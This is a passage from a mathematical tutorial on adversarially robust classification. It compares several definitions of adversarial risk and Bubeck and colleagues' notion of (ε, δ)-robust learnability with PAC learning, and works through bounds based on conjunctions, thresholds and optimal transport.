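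To see why, take d = 1,000 and ε = 10, and consider two conjunctions of 20 bits each with no bit in common. A random input satisfies each with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. There is an over 80% chance that no input in a sample of 100,000 satisfies either, in which case every label is 0 whichever conjunction is the target. But more than half of all inputs have at least 10 of a given conjunction's 20 bits set to 1. The adversary can set the rest to 1 and reach a point where the two conjunctions disagree, and the sample gives the learner no evidence about which to follow.

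Gourdeau's thesis turns this into a lower bound on the number of examples. For large ε the bound is 2^(κε), where κ can be any number below 2, so each extra flip nearly quadruples the bound.

When ε is at most of order log d, the standard PAC algorithm works. It starts with the conjunction of all d bits and deletes every bit that is 0 in an example labelled 1. If the true conjunction is short, examples labelled 1 are common enough for the algorithm to find it exactly. If the true conjunction is long, so many of its bits are 0 in a typical input that the adversary cannot change them all to 1. The learned conjunction contains all the bits of the true one, so both output 0 throughout the ball around that input.

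This positive result holds for any distribution in which flipping one bit changes an input's probability by at most a fixed factor, including the uniform distribution. The 2021 version of the paper proves the same threshold for chains of if-then-else rules that each test one bit, and the thesis extends the positive half to rules that test any fixed number of bits.

### An adversary against any imperfect classifier

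Diochnos and colleagues instead studied how much an adversary can raise the error-region risk of an already trained classifier. They assumed uniformly distributed inputs and an ordinary error of 0.01. For large d, about 1.17√d flips are enough to raise the risk to 0.5, and about 2.34√d to raise it to 0.99. With 10,000 bits, that is about 117 and 234 flips. The result holds for every true concept and every classifier with that error.

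The proof uses the error region, the set of inputs where f and c disagree, which here fills 1% of the cube. The adversary succeeds from any input within ε flips of this region. An isoperimetric inequality shows that, among sets of a given size, a ball grows most slowly when enlarged, so it is enough to work out the case of a ball, such as the set of all inputs with at most k ones. The number of ones in a random input is approximately normal, with mean d/2 and standard deviation √d/2. The 1% of inputs with the fewest ones lie at least 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Expanding that set until its edge reaches the mean, where it covers half the cube, takes 2.33 × √d/2 ≈ 1.17√d flips.

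Lowering the ordinary error helps only a little. Diochnos and colleagues also proved that, for every d, √(d ln(1/μ)/2) flips bring a classifier with ordinary error μ to a risk of 0.5. For an error of one in a million and 10,000 bits, that is 263 flips. A classifier that equals c everywhere is immune because it has no error region.

Mahloujifar and colleagues extended the result to all distributions with independent coordinates, keeping the √d growth but with worse constants. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are far from independent, and both papers leave open whether anything similar holds for images. An adversary whose number of flips grows faster than log d but slower than √d is too weak for this argument, but it still prevents learning monotone conjunctions from a sample of polynomial size.

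### Choosing between them

The main argument for the corrupted-instance definition is that we can evaluate the loss at a training example using only its label and the classifier. The definition also works when labels are noisy and no true concept exists. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) takes it as the standard adversarial risk.

The corrupted-instance definition can overlook real mistakes. Diochnos and colleagues trained the conjunction algorithm described above on 7,232 uniformly random inputs of 100 bits. When the true conjunction had 20 or more bits, the sample almost never contained an example labelled 1, so the algorithm returned the conjunction of all 100 bits, which had a tiny ordinary error. They then measured how many bits an adversary must flip, on average, for an attack to succeed. The average was about 50 under the corrupted-instance and prediction-change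 definitions, half the length of the learned conjunction. It was about half the length of the true conjunction under the error-region definition, so only 10 for a true conjunction of 20 bits. After those 10 flips the correct label is 1 but the classifier still outputs 0, which the corrupted-instance definition counts as correct.

The error-region definition counts that mistake as an error and assigns the true concept zero risk. But we usually cannot measure the error-region risk without labels for perturbed points, which nobody has, so Wang and colleagues chose the corrupted-instance definition. Diochnos and colleagues reply that defining a risk and estimating it are separate matters, and that the other two risks can serve as approximations.

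Another reply is to let the learner ask for more information. Gourdeau's thesis shows that even if the learner can ask for the labels of points near the training examples, it still needs an exponential amount of data to learn conjunctions robustly under the uniform distribution. In a stronger kind of query, the learner proposes a classifier and finds out whether it matches c throughout a ball around a training example, with a counterexample if it does not. A human labeller would find such queries hard to answer, but if the ball is as large as the adversary's, they make robust learning possible under all distributions for some classes, including conjunctions. With any smaller ball, such learning remains impossible for a wide variety of classes.

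Others keep the corrupted-instance idea but drop the fixed radius. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (2021) lets the radius vary from point to point, because a large radius reduces accuracy wherever the balls of differently labelled points intersect, while a small one gives points far from any boundary less protection than they could have. It aims for the most robust classifier among those with the best possible accuracy. *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* (2021) similarly requires a classifier's label to stay constant around x only as far as the best possible predictor's label does. This avoids penalising the best predictor for having a boundary, but because that predictor is unknown, the loss can no longer be estimated directly from a sample alone.

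## What does it mean for a task to be (ε, δ)-robustly learnable?

Bubeck and colleagues first define robustness for a single classifier. In their Definition 2.2, a classifier f is (ε, δ)-robust for a pair of distributions (D₀, D₁), one for each label, if its robust error at radius ε is at most δ on each distribution.

In the interval example at ε = 1, the threshold at 0.5 has robust errors of 0 on D₀ and 0.5 on D₁. It is therefore (1, 0.5)-robust but not (1, 0.25)-robust, even though its two errors average 0.25. The threshold at 0 is (1, 0)-robust.

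A learner that already knew D₀ and D₁ would have nothing to learn. Definition 2.3 therefore describes a classification task as a family 𝒟 of pairs. The learner knows the family but not which pair D = (D₀, D₁) it faces. It receives n independent samples from D₀ and n from D₁, knows which are which, and outputs a classifier. The task is (ε, δ)-robustly learnable with n samples if

there is a learner A such that, for every D in 𝒟, Pr[A outputs a classifier that is (ε, δ)-robust for D] ≥ 2/3.

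The probability is over the draw of the 2n samples. The definition sets no limit on computing time. The 2018 text uses the term classification "algorithm", but Bubeck and colleagues changed this in the 2019 conference version to a "mapping" from datasets to classifiers, which need not be practical to compute.

### A learner for shifted intervals

We can turn the interval example into a task by shifting both intervals by the same real number s. For every s, the family contains the pair in which D₀ is uniform from s − 2 to s − 1 and D₁ is uniform from s + 1 to s + 2. The learner does not know s. It places a threshold t midway between the largest sample from D₀ and the smallest sample from D₁, and answers 1 at or above t.

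1. Let a be the gap between the largest sample from D₀ and the end of its interval at s − 1, and let b be the gap between the smallest sample from D₁ and the start of its interval at s + 1. Then t = s + (b − a)/2.
2. By the formulas for the unshifted intervals, the larger of the two robust errors is ε − 1 + |t − s|, or 0 if that is negative. The threshold is therefore (ε, δ)-robust whenever |t − s| is at most r = 1 + δ − ε.
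3. This holds if both gaps are at most 2r. The chance that all n samples from a class miss the stretch of length 2r nearest the threshold is (1 − 2r)ⁿ, so the learner fails with probability at most 2(1 − 2r)ⁿ.

The table gives the smallest n for which this bound is at most 1/3.

| Radius ε | Error level δ | Allowed distance r from s | Samples from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
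| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 18 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 89 |
| 1.25 | 0.3 | 0.05 | 18 |

At ε = 0.5, a single sample from each class is always enough, because t is never more than 0.5 from s. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, no sample size is enough for any learner. The classifier would have to switch from 0 to 1 exactly at s, but a finite sample always leaves a range of possible values for s.

### The order of the quantifiers

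The learner comes first in Definition 2.3, and the pair comes second. One learner has to cope with every pair in the family.

If we swapped the two quantifiers, the condition would require only that for every pair D there be a learner that succeeds on D. The learner could then depend on the pair, so it could ignore its samples and output a classifier suited to D. For the shifted intervals, the learner for s would always output the threshold at s. The condition would therefore require only that a robust classifier exist for each pair.

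That weaker condition is called robust feasibility (Definition 2.5). A task is (ε, δ)-robustly feasible if every pair in the family has an (ε, δ)-robust classifier. Learnability implies feasibility at the same ε and δ, because a learner that succeeds on D with probability 2/3 must sometimes output a robust classifier for D, so one exists. The converse can fail. For example, the shifted intervals are (1, 0)-robustly feasible because of the threshold at s, but as we just saw, they are not (1, 0)-robustly learnable.

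We could also choose the classifier first and require a single f to be robust for every pair in the family. This again makes the data irrelevant, but it is far too strict. D₁ at s = −1.5 and D₀ at s = 1.5 are both uniform from −0.5 to 0.5, so every classifier has an error of at least 1/2 in one of these two cases.

Definition 2.3 also fixes n before the pair, so the same number of samples has to be enough for the whole family. For example, the family could be all pairs in which D₀ and D₁ are uniform on two disjoint finite sets of whole numbers, with ε = 0.4. A learner can give every point on the line the label of the nearest number it has seen. For any particular pair, enough samples will include every number and bring the robust error to 0. But for any fixed n, the family contains pairs of sets so large that the samples include almost none of their members. The learner has to guess the rest,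 and for some pairs it gets about half of them wrong on at least one class. This task is therefore not learnable at small δ with any n under Definition 2.3, although it would be learnable at every δ above 0 if n could depend on D.

### Error on each class

Bubeck and colleagues sample examples of each label separately and score the classifier separately on each, as in Kearns's variant of PAC learning. *Recent Results on Boolean Concept Learning*, by Kearns, Li and colleagues, uses the same set-up for a learner that must tell lions from other animals. A rule that never labels an animal a lion would be right about almost every animal, but its error on lions would be 1.

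The same happens with robust error. If 1% of inputs have label 1, a classifier that always answers 0 has an overall robust error of 0.01 at every radius. Limiting the overall error to δ would allow an error of up to 100δ on the rare class. But a classifier with an error of at most δ on each class has an overall error of at most δ, whatever the proportions. Bubeck and colleagues assume balanced classes, so the overall error and the larger of the two class errors differ by at most a factor of 2.

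Because Definition 2.3 uses a separate sample for each label, its n can understate how much data must be collected. If examples arrive in a mixed stream in which 1% have label 1, collecting 18 examples with that label takes about 1,800 draws on average, and n does not include the extra draws.

### A family of pairs instead of a concept class

Definition 2.3 does not restrict the classifier to a fixed set, so the learner may output any function from inputs to labels and is improper by default. The learner is given the family 𝒟 in advance.

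Montasser and colleagues instead fix a class of classifiers and a perturbation set, allow any distribution over labelled inputs, and compare the learner with the best classifier in the class. The class lets them distinguish proper from improper learners, and they define proper learning separately. The nearest equivalent to this class in Bubeck and colleagues' setup is a set containing one robust classifier for each pair in a feasible task. For the shifted intervals at ε = 1 and δ = 0, this set contains the threshold at s for every s. Their definition allows a learner to choose from this set but does not require it.

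A family of pairs can also specify which distributions may occur, which a concept class cannot. The shifted intervals always leave a gap of 2 between the classes. If we replaced them with all pairs of distributions that some threshold separates, the new family would include a pair in which D₀ always produces 0 and D₁ always produces 0.1. No classifier can be robust for both at ε = 1. The two tasks have the same concept class, thresholds, but only the task with shifted intervals is robustly feasible at ε = 1.

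Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan later used the same form in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), which describes a task by two distributions and requires a robust classifier to do well on each.

### A fixed radius and a fixed error level

A PAC learner must meet any required accuracy and failure probability, which it receives as inputs in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025). The definition of (ε, δ)-robust learnability (Definition 2.3) instead fixes ε and δ, so a task may be learnable for some values and not for others.

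Fixing δ makes sense because the best achievable robust error may be well above zero. For the intervals at ε = 1.25, we can match each x from D₁ between 1 and 1.5 with the point x − 2.5 from D₀. The midpoint is within 1.25 of both, so whichever label a classifier gives it, the classifier incurs the loss at one of the two points. This matching covers half of each class, so the two robust errors add up to at least 0.5, and no classifier can get below 0.25 on both. A definition that required learnability for every δ > 0 would class this task as unlearnable, although the threshold learner reaches 0.3 with 18 samples from each class. Montasser and colleagues can require every accuracy because they keep to the realizable and agnostic settings, applied to robust error.

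If a task is learnable at some ε and δ, the same learner also succeeds at any smaller radius and any larger error level. But a proof that no learner reaches an error of 0.01 would leave open whether one can reach 0.02. The follow-up by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), defines robust classification with an accuracy of 0.99 on each class, which is δ = 0.01. Its hardness result for efficient learners covers any accuracy noticeably better than chance, so it also applies at much larger δ. Degwekar and colleagues likewise call a large constant accuracy a "proxy for successful classification".

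### Raising the success probability

The success probability of 2/3 is also fixed. Bubeck and colleagues remark that it is an arbitrary constant above 1/2, and that it is "easy to see" that O(n log(1/η)) samples raise it to 1 − η. They give no proof, but the natural one is to run the learner many times on fresh samples and take a majority vote of the resulting classifiers.

We say a run is good if its classifier is (ε, δ)-robust for the given pair. If exactly two thirds of the runs are good, we can bound the robust error of the vote on either class.

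1. If the vote makes a robust mistake at an input x, then there is a point within distance ε of x at which at least half of all the classifiers are wrong.
2. At most a third of all the runs are bad. So at least 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6 of all the runs are both good and wrong at that point.
3. Each good classifier incurs the loss on at most a share δ of the inputs. Averaged over inputs, the share of all runs that are good and incur the loss is therefore at most 2δ/3.
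4. This share can reach 1/6 on at most (2δ/3)/(1/6) = 4δ of the inputs, so the robust error of the vote is at most 4δ.

In practice the share of good runs can fall slightly below two thirds. With 519 runs, it is at least 0.6 with probability 0.99, by Hoeffding's inequality, and the same argument then gives an error level of 6δ. The number of runs grows in proportion to log(1/η), as in the remark, but the error level rises by a constant factor. If every run is good, the factor is 2. Hanneke and Shaeiri use this version of the argument to bound the robust error of a vote by twice the average robust error of the voters. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) gives a sharper form that counts only voters who are wrong at the same point.

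Alternatively, we can test the classifiers and keep the best one. The chance that five independent runs all fail is at most 1/3⁵, or about 0.4%. We measure each classifier's robust error on held-out examples from each class, and keep the classifier for which the larger of the two class errors is lowest. For δ = 0.01, standard Chernoff bounds show that 11,100 held-out examples per class are enough to get a robust error of at most 2δ with an overall probability of 0.99. More held-out data would bring the factor of 2 closer to 1.

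Selection needs far fewer runs than voting, and it works even if a single run succeeds less than half the time. The bound for voting gets worse as the success probability falls toward 1/2, reaching 11δ at 0.55. Selection also returns a classifier that the original learner produced, so a proper learner stays proper. Hanneke and Shaeiri use selection to preserve properness.

However, selection requires evaluating the robust loss on every held-out example, which can be very slow for a neural network. The number of held-out examples also grows with log(1/η)/δ. If n is much smaller than 1/δ, this number exceeds the O(n log(1/η)) in the remark, while the vote stays within it.

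Ordinary PAC learning avoids the loss of accuracy. Servedio describes the standard method, which he credits to *Equivalence of Models for Polynomial Learnability* (Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, 1988). To get an error of at most α, one runs the learner several times with a target of α/2 and picks the classifier that does best on fresh examples. The imprecision of the test can then add up to α/2 without pushing the error above α. This doesn't carry over to robust learning, because Definition 2.3 doesn't guarantee that the learner can reach δ/2. For the intervals at ε = 1.25 and δ = 0.3, no classifier with an error of 0.15 exists.

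### Why δ has to rise

Even a better method cannot always keep δ unchanged. Consider a task with four possible inputs, the numbers 1 to 4, and let ε = 0.4 and δ = 1/3. D₀ is uniform on 1, 2 and 3. D₁ produces 4 with probability 1/2. It produces one of the other three numbers, j, with probability 1/6 − 2γ, and the remaining two with the higher probability of 1/6 + γ each. The family contains such a pair (D₀, D₁) for each j and every γ with 0 < γ ≤ 1/12.

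A classifier can output 1 on at most one of the inputs 1, 2 and 3 if its robust error on D₀ is to stay within 1/3. To stay within 1/3 on D₁ as well, it must output 1 on input 4 and on exactly one of those three, which we call k. Its error on D₁ is then 1/3 − γ if k ≠ j and 1/3 + 2γ if k = j, so it is robust only if k ≠ j.

A learner that sets k to its single sample from D₀ succeeds with probability exactly 2/3, so the task is (0.4, 1/3)-robustly learnable with n = 1. No learner can guarantee a success probability above 2/3, however many samples it receives, because γ can be so small that the samples give practically no information about j. The learner can then only guess which number to avoid. The remark is therefore false if taken literally, with δ unchanged.

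A small increase in δ is enough to make it work here. At δ = 0.35, any k will do if γ is at most 1/120, and if γ is larger, a sample of moderate size is enough to identify j. For many tasks, δ does not need to increase. For example, the threshold learner for the shifted intervals reaches a success probability of 0.99 at ε = 1 and the same δ = 0.05 in a single run, using 51 samples from each class instead of 18.

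## In what sense is PAC learning the case ε = 0?

Later in the same remark, Bubeck and colleagues state that PAC learning with accuracy α and failure probability 1/3 corresponds to their definition with ε = 0 and δ = α. To make this more precise, they turn a concept class F into a family of pairs of distributions, which we write as 𝒟(F). A pair (D₀, D₁) belongs to 𝒟(F) if some f in F answers 0 on every input that D₀ produces and 1 on every input that D₁ produces. For thresholds on a line, 𝒟(F) contains every pair in which D₀ lies entirely to the left of some point and D₁ lies at that point or to its right.

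The paper gives no proof that PAC learning is the case ε = 0. The robust loss does become the ordinary zero-one loss at ε = 0, but the learning setups still differ. A PAC learner draws examples of all labels together and has to keep its overall error low, while Definition 2.3 provides separate samples for each label and limits the error on each.

### The same letters with different meanings

*On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions* (Kulkarni, 1989) follows the usual PAC convention, in which ε is the accuracy and δ is the failure probability. Montasser and colleagues keep those meanings for robust learning, so they use ε for the error and γ for the radius.

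| Quantity | Here | Bubeck and colleagues | Montasser and colleagues | Most PAC texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius | ε | ε | γ | none |
| Error allowed on each class | δ | δ | none | none |
| PAC accuracy | α | ε′ | ε | ε |
| Failure probability | β | δ′ for PAC learning, 1/3 in Definition 2.3 | δ | δ |
| Number of examples | n per class, m in total | n per class | m in total | m in total |
| Labels | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | −1 and +1 | usually 0 and 1 |
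| VC dimension | v | none | vc(H) | often d |

After the remark, Bubeck and colleagues give the primed letters new meanings, using δ′ for an amount added to the error level and ε′ for an amount subtracted from the radius.

### From a PAC learner to ε = 0

If a PAC learner for F needs m examples to reach accuracy δ/2 with failure probability 1/3, we can use it to learn 𝒟(F) from m samples of each class. NYU's *Homework assignment 1* uses the same argument for efficient learners.

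1. Flip a fair coin m times. For each head, take an unused sample from D₀ and label it 0. For each tail, take an unused sample from D₁ and label it 1. The result is m independent examples from an even mixture of D₀ and D₁, and some f in F labels them all correctly.
2. Run the PAC learner on these examples. With probability at least 2/3, its classifier has an error of at most δ/2 on the mixture.
3. The error on the mixture is the average of the errors on D₀ and D₁. The two errors therefore add up to at most δ, and neither can exceed δ.

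So 𝒟(F) is (0, δ)-robustly learnable with n = m. The accuracy has to be δ/2 because all the mistakes might fall on one class.

For ERM, we can skip both the coin and the halving. The ordinary PAC theorem, applied to D₀ alone, shows that with enough samples it is likely that every classifier in F that fits them has error at most δ on D₀. The same holds for D₁, so any classifier that fits both samples will do. For thresholds at δ = 0.05, the bound from the first section gives 72 samples per class with the coin method and 36 with this one. Dropping the coin also makes the learner deterministic, which suits Definition 2.3, where the probability is over the samples only.

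### From ε = 0 to a PAC learner

In the other direction, the difficulty is that one label may be rare or missing in the stream. Suppose that 𝒟(F) is (0, δ)-robustly learnable with n samples per class, and that we draw m examples from a distribution D that some f in F labels correctly.

1. If each label appears at least n times, give the robust learner n examples of each. These are independent draws from the two halves of D, which form a pair in 𝒟(F). With probability at least 2/3 the classifier has an error of at most δ on each half, and so at most δ on D, whatever the proportions.
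2. If one label appears fewer than n times, always answer with the other label. The error is then the probability of the scarce label.
3. Step 2 fails only if the scarce label has a probability above δ. By a Chernoff bound, a label that common appears at most mδ/2 times with probability at most e^(−mδ/8). If m is at least 2n/δ and at least (8/δ) ln(2/η), the chance of this mistake is at most η.

The NYU solution prints the smaller of two such bounds on m at the end, but the argument needs the larger.

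This PAC learner fails with probability at most 1/3 + η. If 𝒟(F) is also learnable at δ/2, we can make the failure probability as small as we like by repeated runs and selection, as in the previous section. By the two reductions, F is then PAC learnable exactly when 𝒟(F) is (0, δ)-robustly learnable for every δ > 0, where n may depend on δ.

A single δ below 1/2 is enough. Suppose 𝒟(F) is (0, δ)-robustly learnable for one such δ with n samples per class, but F has infinite VC dimension. Then F can label some set of 2N points in every possible way, with N far larger than n. Give N of these points, chosen at random, the label 1 and the rest the label 0, and let D₀ and D₁ be uniform on the points labelled 0 and 1. The samples give almost no information about the labels of the other points, so the classifier's errors on the two classes add up to about 1. One of them therefore exceeds δ, which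 contradicts the assumption. So the VC dimension must be finite, and ERM succeeds at every error level. Kearns calls it weak learning when the error on each class is only slightly below 1/2. If we ignore computing time, a fixed class that is weakly learnable is also fully learnable.

### How many examples each version needs

The two notions agree on which classes are learnable, but they can require very different numbers of examples. One example is a class from *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* (Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues, 2026). The class contains the classifier that outputs 1 everywhere on the real line and, for each real number c, the classifier that outputs 0 at c and 1 everywhere else.

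In every pair in 𝒟(F), D₀ produces the same number c every time. A single sample reveals c, so the task is (0, 0)-robustly learnable with n = 1. A PAC learner discovers c only if c appears in the stream. It can answer 1 everywhere until it sees a 0, and 110 examples are enough for this strategy when α = 0.01 and β = 1/3. No number of examples guarantees an error of exactly 0, because c may be arbitrarily rare. The number of examples required grows in proportion to 1/α for any learner, so the factor 1/δ in the second reduction is sometimes unavoidable.

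For thresholds, most of the same factor is unnecessary. At δ = 0.05, n = 36, so the reduction needs 2 × 36/0.05 = 1,440 examples, while ordinary ERM needs 36 for the same accuracy and a failure probability of 1/3. If a label makes up 5% of the stream, misclassifying half of its examples would add only 0.025 to the overall error, but the reduction still requires an error of at most 0.05 on that label. According to *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (2024), the best learners in the realizable setting reach an error of order (v + ln(1/β))/m, so the number of examples they need grows with 1/α. If n grows with 1/δ, the number the reduction needs grows with 1/δ².

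The error levels do not match exactly either, because a low overall error can hide a high error on a rare label.

### Constant concepts

A classifier that always answers 1 contributes no pairs to 𝒟(F), because it labels no input 0 and so has no possible D₀. Adding or removing the two constant classifiers leaves 𝒟(F) unchanged. The change also does not affect whether F is PAC learnable, since adding two classifiers raises the VC dimension by at most 2.

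It can matter when we restrict what the learner may output. *Problem Set 2* (2023), from a course on the theory of machine learning, asks students to convert a two-source learner with outputs in a class H into a PAC learner. The PAC learner may output classifiers from H and also the two constant classifiers, which step 2 of the reduction needs. In an extreme case, F contains only the classifier that always answers 1, and H contains only the one that always answers 0. Then 𝒟(F) is empty, so any learner satisfies Definition 2.3, but a PAC learner restricted to H is wrong on every input.

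### The older two-source model

The variant of PAC learning with a separate source for each label was in use by the 1980s. Kearns and colleagues describe the sources as a box with two buttons: POS produces a random example with label 1, and NEG produces one with label 0.

Definition 2.3 applied to 𝒟(F) at ε = 0 is nearly the same as PAC learning. The main differences are that Bubeck and colleagues fix the error level and the failure probability, supply equal numbers of examples with each label, and set no limit on running time.

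Kearns separates the sources to study learners that need only one of them. The standard algorithm for conjunctions, which works by deleting conditions, uses only positive examples. For inputs of d bits, where a conjunction may require any bit to be 0 or 1, (2d/α)(ln(2d) + ln(1/β)) positive examples are enough. With d = 20, α = 0.05 and β = 1/3, that is about 3,830. No algorithm can learn conjunctions from negative examples alone.

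Kearns credits the equivalence with the one-source model to Haussler and colleagues, whose journal paper appeared in 1991. They gave conditions under which several variants of Valiant's model have the same polynomially learnable classes. The reductions above are consistent with this result, since mixing and counting examples takes little time. *Problem Set #3* (Servedio, 2023) sets the equivalence as an exercise.

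Valiant's 1984 model is not equivalent to either version. His learner was not allowed to answer 1 where the truth was 0. Hanneke and colleagues point out that it also received only positive examples, but could ask for the label of any input. The class of classifiers that answer 1 everywhere except at a single point c is not learnable under these rules. If the positive examples are spread over the line, a classifier that covers most of them must answer 1 at many points the learner has never checked, and any of those could be c. With two sources, one sample from D₀ reveals c. Hanneke and colleagues prove that strictly fewer classes are learnable in Valiant's model than in PAC learning, but strictly more than from positive examples without label queries.

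### Tasks outside PAC learning

Even at ε = 0, Definition 2.3 covers tasks that do not come from any concept class. One reason is that a family can contain far fewer pairs than 𝒟(F).

We adapt an example from Kulkarni. Inputs are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, and the set of inputs with label 1 is either the whole interval or some finite set of points. This class has infinite VC dimension, so it is not PAC learnable. But a finite set has probability zero under the uniform distribution, so we can almost surely tell which case holds from a single example. ERM can still fail, because if every input has label 1, a classifier that outputs 1 only at the sample points makes no mistakes on the sample but has an error of 1.

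We can get a family of pairs by adding a stretch from 1 to 2 that always has label 1 and a stretch from 2 to 3 that always has label 0, and drawing inputs uniformly from 0 to 3. If we ignore events of probability zero, the infinite class now produces only two pairs. If any sample from D₁ falls below 1, the truth is the whole interval. Otherwise the learner assumes the truth is a finite set. With two samples from D₁, the learner is right with probability at least 3/4, so the task is (0, 0)-robustly learnable with n = 2.

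Benedek and Itai proved that a class is learnable under a single known distribution P exactly when, for every α, some finite set of classifiers approximates every member of the class to within error α. For thresholds under the uniform distribution on [0, 1], a set of about ten thresholds is enough at α = 0.05. If N(α) is the size of the smallest such set, learning requires at least log₂((1 − β)N(2α)) examples.

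If a family allows many distributions but not all of them, the lower bound implies that N(α) must stay below a common limit across the distributions in the family. Benedek and Itai conjectured that this condition is also sufficient for learnability. Dudley, Kulkarni and two co-authors disproved this with a class that meets the condition but is not learnable, as *Do PAC-Learners Learn the Marginal Distribution?* (2023) recounts. The VC dimension therefore has no equally simple replacement once we restrict the distributions.

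*Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011) uses a format close to Bubeck and colleagues'. It defines learnability for a set of distribution-function pairs, with a success probability of 2/3, but each pair still includes a function that gives the correct label of every input.

Definition 2.3 allows D₀ and D₁ to overlap, so it does not need such a function. In the fridge example where one carton in ten breaks the rule, if half of the fridges are cold, then D₁, the temperatures of fridges whose milk kept for a week, comes from cold fridges 90% of the time and warm ones 10% of the time. For D₀ the proportions are reversed. Any classifier's errors on D₀ and D₁ add up to at least 0.2, so none can get below 0.1 on both. The true threshold achieves exactly 0.1 on each. A task consisting of this pair is therefore (0, 0.1)-robustly learnable, but not (0, 0.05)-robustly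 learnable with any number of samples.

### An absolute bound on the error

Agnostic PAC learning also applies to the cartons, but it sets the allowed error relative to that of the best threshold. With α = 0.05, an agnostic learner for thresholds must achieve an overall error of at most 0.05 when no cartons break the rule, 0.15 when one in ten does, and 0.25 when one in five does. The learner does not need to be given the noise level in advance.

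Definition 2.3 sets one error level, δ, for the whole family. If the family includes every noise level up to 0.2, δ must be at least 0.2. A learner with an error of 0.2 on a noise-free pair would then meet the definition, although it would fail the agnostic standard.

The agnostic standard can also be the weaker of the two. Suppose D₁ is uniform on [1, 2] and D₀ is uniform on [0, 1] ∪ [2, 3]. With balanced classes, the best threshold classifier outputs 1 for inputs of at least 1 and has an error of 0.25, so an agnostic learner for thresholds may have an error as high as 0.25 + α. A task consisting of this pair is (0, 0)-robustly learnable without any samples, since the learner can always return the classifier that outputs 1 on [1, 2] and 0 elsewhere.

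Montasser and colleagues used the relative standard in their agnostic definition of robust learning, which becomes ordinary agnostic learning when U(x) = {x}. The relative standard suits a designer who has chosen a class of classifiers and wants the best one in it. An absolute bound is more useful for asking whether a task can be solved at all, as Bubeck and colleagues did.

### Zero is not the limit of small radii

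PAC learning is the case where ε is exactly 0, and the robust error there can differ from its value at every positive ε, however small. Let D₀ be uniform from 0 to 1, with correct label 0 everywhere, and let f output 1 on the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers) and 0 on all others. The ordinary error of f on D₀ is 0 because the rationals have probability zero. For any η > 0, we can list the rationals in a sequence and cover the k-th one with an interval of length η/2ᵏ, so that the intervals have a total length of at most η. But every interval of positive length contains a rational, so for every ε above 0, each input has a wrong answer within distance ε, and the robust error is 1.

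In general, as ε shrinks towards 0, the robust error on D₀ falls to the probability of the region where f is wrong, together with its edge. Inputs on the edge have wrong answers arbitrarily close to them. For a threshold, the edge is one point, which has probability zero under a uniform distribution, so the limit equals the ordinary error. For the rational-number classifier, the edge includes every irrational number.

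A learner can have this defect too. We can reverse the answer of the threshold learner for the shifted intervals from the previous section at every rational number. All the distributions in that task are uniform, so the change doesn't affect the ordinary error, and the learner still meets Definition 2.3 at ε = 0. But its robust error is now 1 on both classes at every positive radius. A proof that a learner succeeds at ε = 0 therefore doesn't guarantee that it succeeds at any positive radius.

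The families 𝒟(F) have a more basic problem, which the previous section showed for thresholds at ε = 1 with two inputs 0.1 apart. It arises at every ε above 0 if F contains a non-constant classifier f. A straight line from an input that f labels 0 to one that it labels 1 can be divided into steps shorter than 2ε. At least one step has endpoints with different labels. If D₀ always produces one of these endpoints and D₁ always produces the other, the pair (D₀, D₁) belongs to 𝒟(F). The midpoint of the step is within ε of both endpoints, so whichever label a classifier gives it, the classifier has a robust error of 1 on D₀ or on D₁.

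So 𝒟(F) is not (ε, δ)-robustly feasible for any positive ε and any δ below 1. This holds even when F contains only one threshold, which a PAC learner can output without seeing any examples. To extend the remark to robust learning, we therefore have to remove the pairs that are too close together from 𝒟(F) as well as raise ε. The shifted intervals do this by keeping a gap of 2 between the classes, and Montasser and colleagues' realizable setting does it by allowing only distributions on which some member of the hypothesis class has a robust error of 0.

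## When does a robust classifier exist, and is that enough to learn one?

For the intervals at ε = 1.25, we matched inputs from D₁ with inputs from D₀ that were 2.5 away and concluded that no classifier could have robust error below 0.25 on both classes. The same kind of matching gives the lowest achievable robust error, averaged over the two classes, for any pair of distributions.

### Matching inputs that an adversary can confuse

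An adversary can move two inputs to the same point exactly when they are at most 2ε apart. If two such inputs have different labels, every classifier incurs the ε-robust loss on at least one of them.

A coupling of D₀ and D₁ is a rule for drawing pairs (x, x′) so that x on its own follows D₀ and x′ on its own follows D₁. Let T_ε be the smallest probability, over all couplings, that x and x′ lie more than 2ε apart. This is an optimal transport cost. If D₀ is a pile of earth that we have to rearrange into the shape of D₁, moving earth is free up to a distance of 2ε and costs 1 per unit of earth beyond that. When the two classes are equally likely, the least achievable robust error is

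R_ε = ½(1 − T_ε).

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) proved this for all measurable classifiers. *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings* (Pydi and Jog, 2019) gave a simpler proof for classifiers that output 1 on a closed set.

When each class consists of N equally likely inputs, the formula follows from a classical theorem about graphs. The graph here has an edge between any two inputs that have different labels and are at most 2ε apart.

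1. Every classifier incurs the loss at one end or both ends of each line.
2. Conversely, take any set of inputs that touches every line. The classifier that answers 1 within ε of the remaining inputs from D₁, and 0 elsewhere, incurs the loss only on that set.
3. The fewest losses possible is therefore the size of the smallest set that touches every line. By the König–Egerváry theorem, this equals M, the largest number of lines of which no two share an end.
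4. The least robust error is M/2N. The best coupling matches M of the N inputs in each class within 2ε, so T_ε = 1 − M/N, and the formula gives the same value.

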